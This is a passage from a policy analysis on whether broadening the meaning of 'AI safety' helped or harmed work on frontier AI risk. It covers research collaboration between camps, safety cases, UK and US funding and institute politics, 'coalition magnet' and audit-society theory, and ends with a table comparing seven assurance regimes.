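Sharing a name does not seem to have brought safety and ethics researchers together. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stayed inside one camp and that only 9.5% of the papers they studied mixed the two vocabularies. When they paired researchers from opposite camps, 16.9% of the pairs could be linked through five or fewer steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the camp labels at random.

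Roytburg and Miller found that the camps depend on a few go-betweens, but most of that concentration comes from the way academic co-authorship works in general. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, and on 53% after shuffling. Roytburg and Miller also pooled their collaboration data from 2020 to 2025, so they cannot tell whether the camps moved closer after governments widened "AI safety" in 2023. Neither camp consists of people who test commercial products such as bank chatbots.

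They recommend shared benchmarks, for instance one that requires a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly. Such a test could serve both camps if a model had to pass each part. Averaging the two scores would bring back the problem that Yu and colleagues found.

Meetings that take AI safety in its wider sense have brought together more varied allies. The Columbia Convening of November 2024 had more than 45 participants. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* has co-authors from organisations as different as Google DeepMind, Meta, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry. The participants mapped free tools for making AI systems safer and drew up a research agenda that informed the French government's AI summit in February 2025. Much of the shared work concerned content filters, which are more useful for products than for measuring dangerous capabilities, though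 the agenda also covered safeguards for agents. The participants acknowledged that trust-and-safety and responsible-AI teams still used different terms and worked separately.

The safety case is a better example of a tool that work on frontier risk has adopted from another field. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Fearnley and Habli trace it to the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago and note that researchers now write safety cases about existential risk. They consider this a benefit of the wider meaning, because developers also have to explain for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

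In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of damaging engineering tools such as the "safety case" and "red-teaming" by borrowing the terms and emptying them of meaning. Engineers test a system against a level of risk that society has accepted. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have no such agreed limit and are in effect choosing their own. On this view, people worried about extinction have diluted the engineers' concept of safety, rather than the reverse.

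Their complaint about missing thresholds is fair, and it applies to product testers too, since a bank also chooses its own error limit. But Starr's kind of limit is hard to apply to loss of control. Engineers can use years of records to estimate how often a pump fails, but nobody has comparable records of advanced AI escaping control. For some time, a frontier safety case may have to rest on weaker evidence than a nuclear one.

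### Money and people

A proper test of the claim about money would compare each institute's yearly budget and staff, split by subject, with public spending on assurance markets. Government announcements are a poor substitute because they give single sums for different periods, though the British ones allow a rough comparison.

| British programme | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Innovation Challenge, ended March 2025 | A little over £500,000 | Bias audits |
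| AI Assurance Innovation Fund, announced September 2025 | £11 million | Assurance tools for highly capable AI |
| Two programmes, announced September 2026 | £115 million | AI and biosecurity; incidents involving AI agents |

The public money in the table moved from ordinary products to severe risks, the opposite of what dilution would have caused. If the £10 million for NPL's measurement centre covers its four-year contract, it comes to £2.5 million a year. These figures don't rule out a loss inside the institute, but the assurance market has probably not taken much of the Treasury's money for frontier risk.

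The American consortium also brought in little money. About 280 members paying $1,000 a year would generate roughly $280,000 in fees. Any coalition effect there must have come from members' expertise, data and political support.

A bank that pays to test its savings chatbot is not diverting money from work on frontier risk, because it would not otherwise have paid to test for weapons knowledge. The money most at risk of diversion comes from donors and investors who care about severe risks but back commercial assurance companies in the hope that work on those risks will also benefit. The best evidence of such a spillover so far is AIUC's donation to AVERI, and it is weak.

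Commercial testing can divert people from frontier work more easily than it can divert a bank's money. Christina Knight went from the American institute to Scale AI, and AIUC's founders came from Anthropic and METR. These moves from frontier organisations into commercial testing are the opposite of what the workforce claim predicts, though they involve only three people, all of whom still work on evaluation or safety in some form. The British plan for an assurance profession might eventually train people for frontier jobs, but its consortium began work only in June 2026.

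The claim about thinly spread expertise has the least evidence behind it. Albergotti compared a broad AI safety agency to an American workplace safety regulator that also had to deal with discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. This is a reasonable warning about one team doing everything, but a large agency can employ different specialists. NIST, for example, gave its consortium a separate group for chemical and biological security.

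### The politics of a broad word

The wider meaning was already raising political concerns by early 2024. An attendee at a discussion by the committee that advises the White House on AI told Albergotti that grouping content moderation with bioweapons could make "AI safety" sound like what conservatives call "woke AI". Eleven months later, Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) attributed the change partly to rivalry with China and partly to the use of "AI safety" for subjects it called highly partisan, such as emotional harm.

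The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, feared that work on frontier risk would suffer. It believed the new focus covered only harms with a clear perpetrator and left out systems that malfunction or deceive. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane works. Ten days later, Peter Kyle wrote in a letter to Parliament that risks might also come from the models themselves, which partly answered this concern.

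The stigma seems to have hurt the word "safety" more than the work on frontier risk, which both governments continued after renaming their institutes. Some work on severe risks did narrow, as in the American order's focus on cyber capabilities, but nobody has linked that choice to arguments about bias.

A broad remit did not clearly protect the institutes' budgets. The British institute kept its broad remit and survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024, as the coalition effect predicts. The American institute survived the change from Biden to Trump by taking a security mandate. When Andy Burnham broke up DSIT in 2026, the British institute, by then focused on security, had a new home before some of DSIT's other teams. In the last two cases, a clear link to national security seems to have protected the institutes better than a broad remit.

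### Coalition magnets and the comfort of an audit

The political scientists Daniel Béland and Robert Cox use the term "coalition magnet" for an idea vague enough to attract groups with different interests. Their examples are sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity. Vagueness alone is not enough, because somebody also has to use the idea to build an alliance. In *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change*, Mohun Himmelweit and Lee applied the concept to differences in how Germany, England, Japan and South Korea expanded childcare.

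A minister can take "AI safety" to mean economic growth, a bank fewer complaints, and a frontier researcher control of dangerous models. They can all support the same institute or law as long as nobody has to decide what to test first. California's SB 813 originally set priorities with a list of severe risks, but it became law without the list. Removing the list may not be what won the governor's signature, because the bill changed in other ways too. But the final text gives every kind of verifier a reason to support it without guaranteeing that frontier risks will be covered.

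Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) helps to explain why members of such an alliance may not notice what they have lost. Power, an accounting scholar, argued that audits had spread through British public life partly because they reassured people. Auditors increasingly checked an organisation's own control systems instead of its work, and organisations changed what they did so that auditors could check it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a good modern example because it covers an organisation's system for managing AI.

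Together, the two ideas explain how a wider meaning can both help and harm work on frontier risk. The broad word attracts support while people are founding institutes, passing laws and announcing funds. The harm comes later, when somebody turns the word into tests and picks the ones that are cheap, repeatable and useful to paying clients. A certificate then reassures every member of the alliance, including those concerned about a risk that nobody examined. Power's account fits management certificates better than the work of CAISI or METR, which test the models themselves.

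If this explanation is right, the wider meaning of "AI safety" should do the least harm to work on frontier risk where a document sets separate tests for severe risks. The EU's code of practice does this, but AIUC-1 and MLCommons' grades do so only partly.

### The seven cases compared

The table applies the four questions for reading a policy text to each case, then gives the main evidence on each hypothesis.

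| Case | Harms listed | Object tested | What counts as passing | Who wrote it or asked for it | Dilution | Coalition effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing vendors' marketing | Mostly errors, bias, leaks and attacks | Mostly finished products | Limits agreed with the client | Vendors, for buyers | Broad labels could mislead buyers | A few firms also do frontier work |
| United Kingdom | Social and severe harms, then mainly severe ones | Models by the institute; products by the market | No common pass mark | Ministers and officials | No sign of public money leaving frontier work | Assurance money went to highly capable AI |
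| United States | Mainly severe risks, with growing weight on cyberattacks | Mainly frontier models | Unpublished | Officials, with vendors' help on security | The word suffered more than the work | Members brought expertise but little cash |
| Singapore and Japan | Quality faults, harmful content and attacks | Applications | In Singapore, each organisation's own limit | Officials, with vendors' methods in Singapore | Official emphasis on reliability; no measured loss | Joint work on testing agents |
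| MLCommons | Twelve kinds of harmful content | General-purpose chatbots | Mostly a comparison with reference models | Developers, academics and vendors | The overall grade can hide weapons failures | Industry paid for a shared method |
| Certificates and EU law | Product harms and systemic risks, in separate chapters of the law | Management, products and models | Working procedures or legal requirements | Standards committees and legislators | Certificates can reassure too much | One law covers both, with separate duties |
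| Evaluators, insurers and private verifiers | From wrong answers to mass casualties | Agents, models and developers | Controls, audits or compliance with a framework | Founders, non-profits and legislators | Severe risks are a small part of AIUC-1 and absent from California's final list of duties | AIUC helped to fund AVERI |
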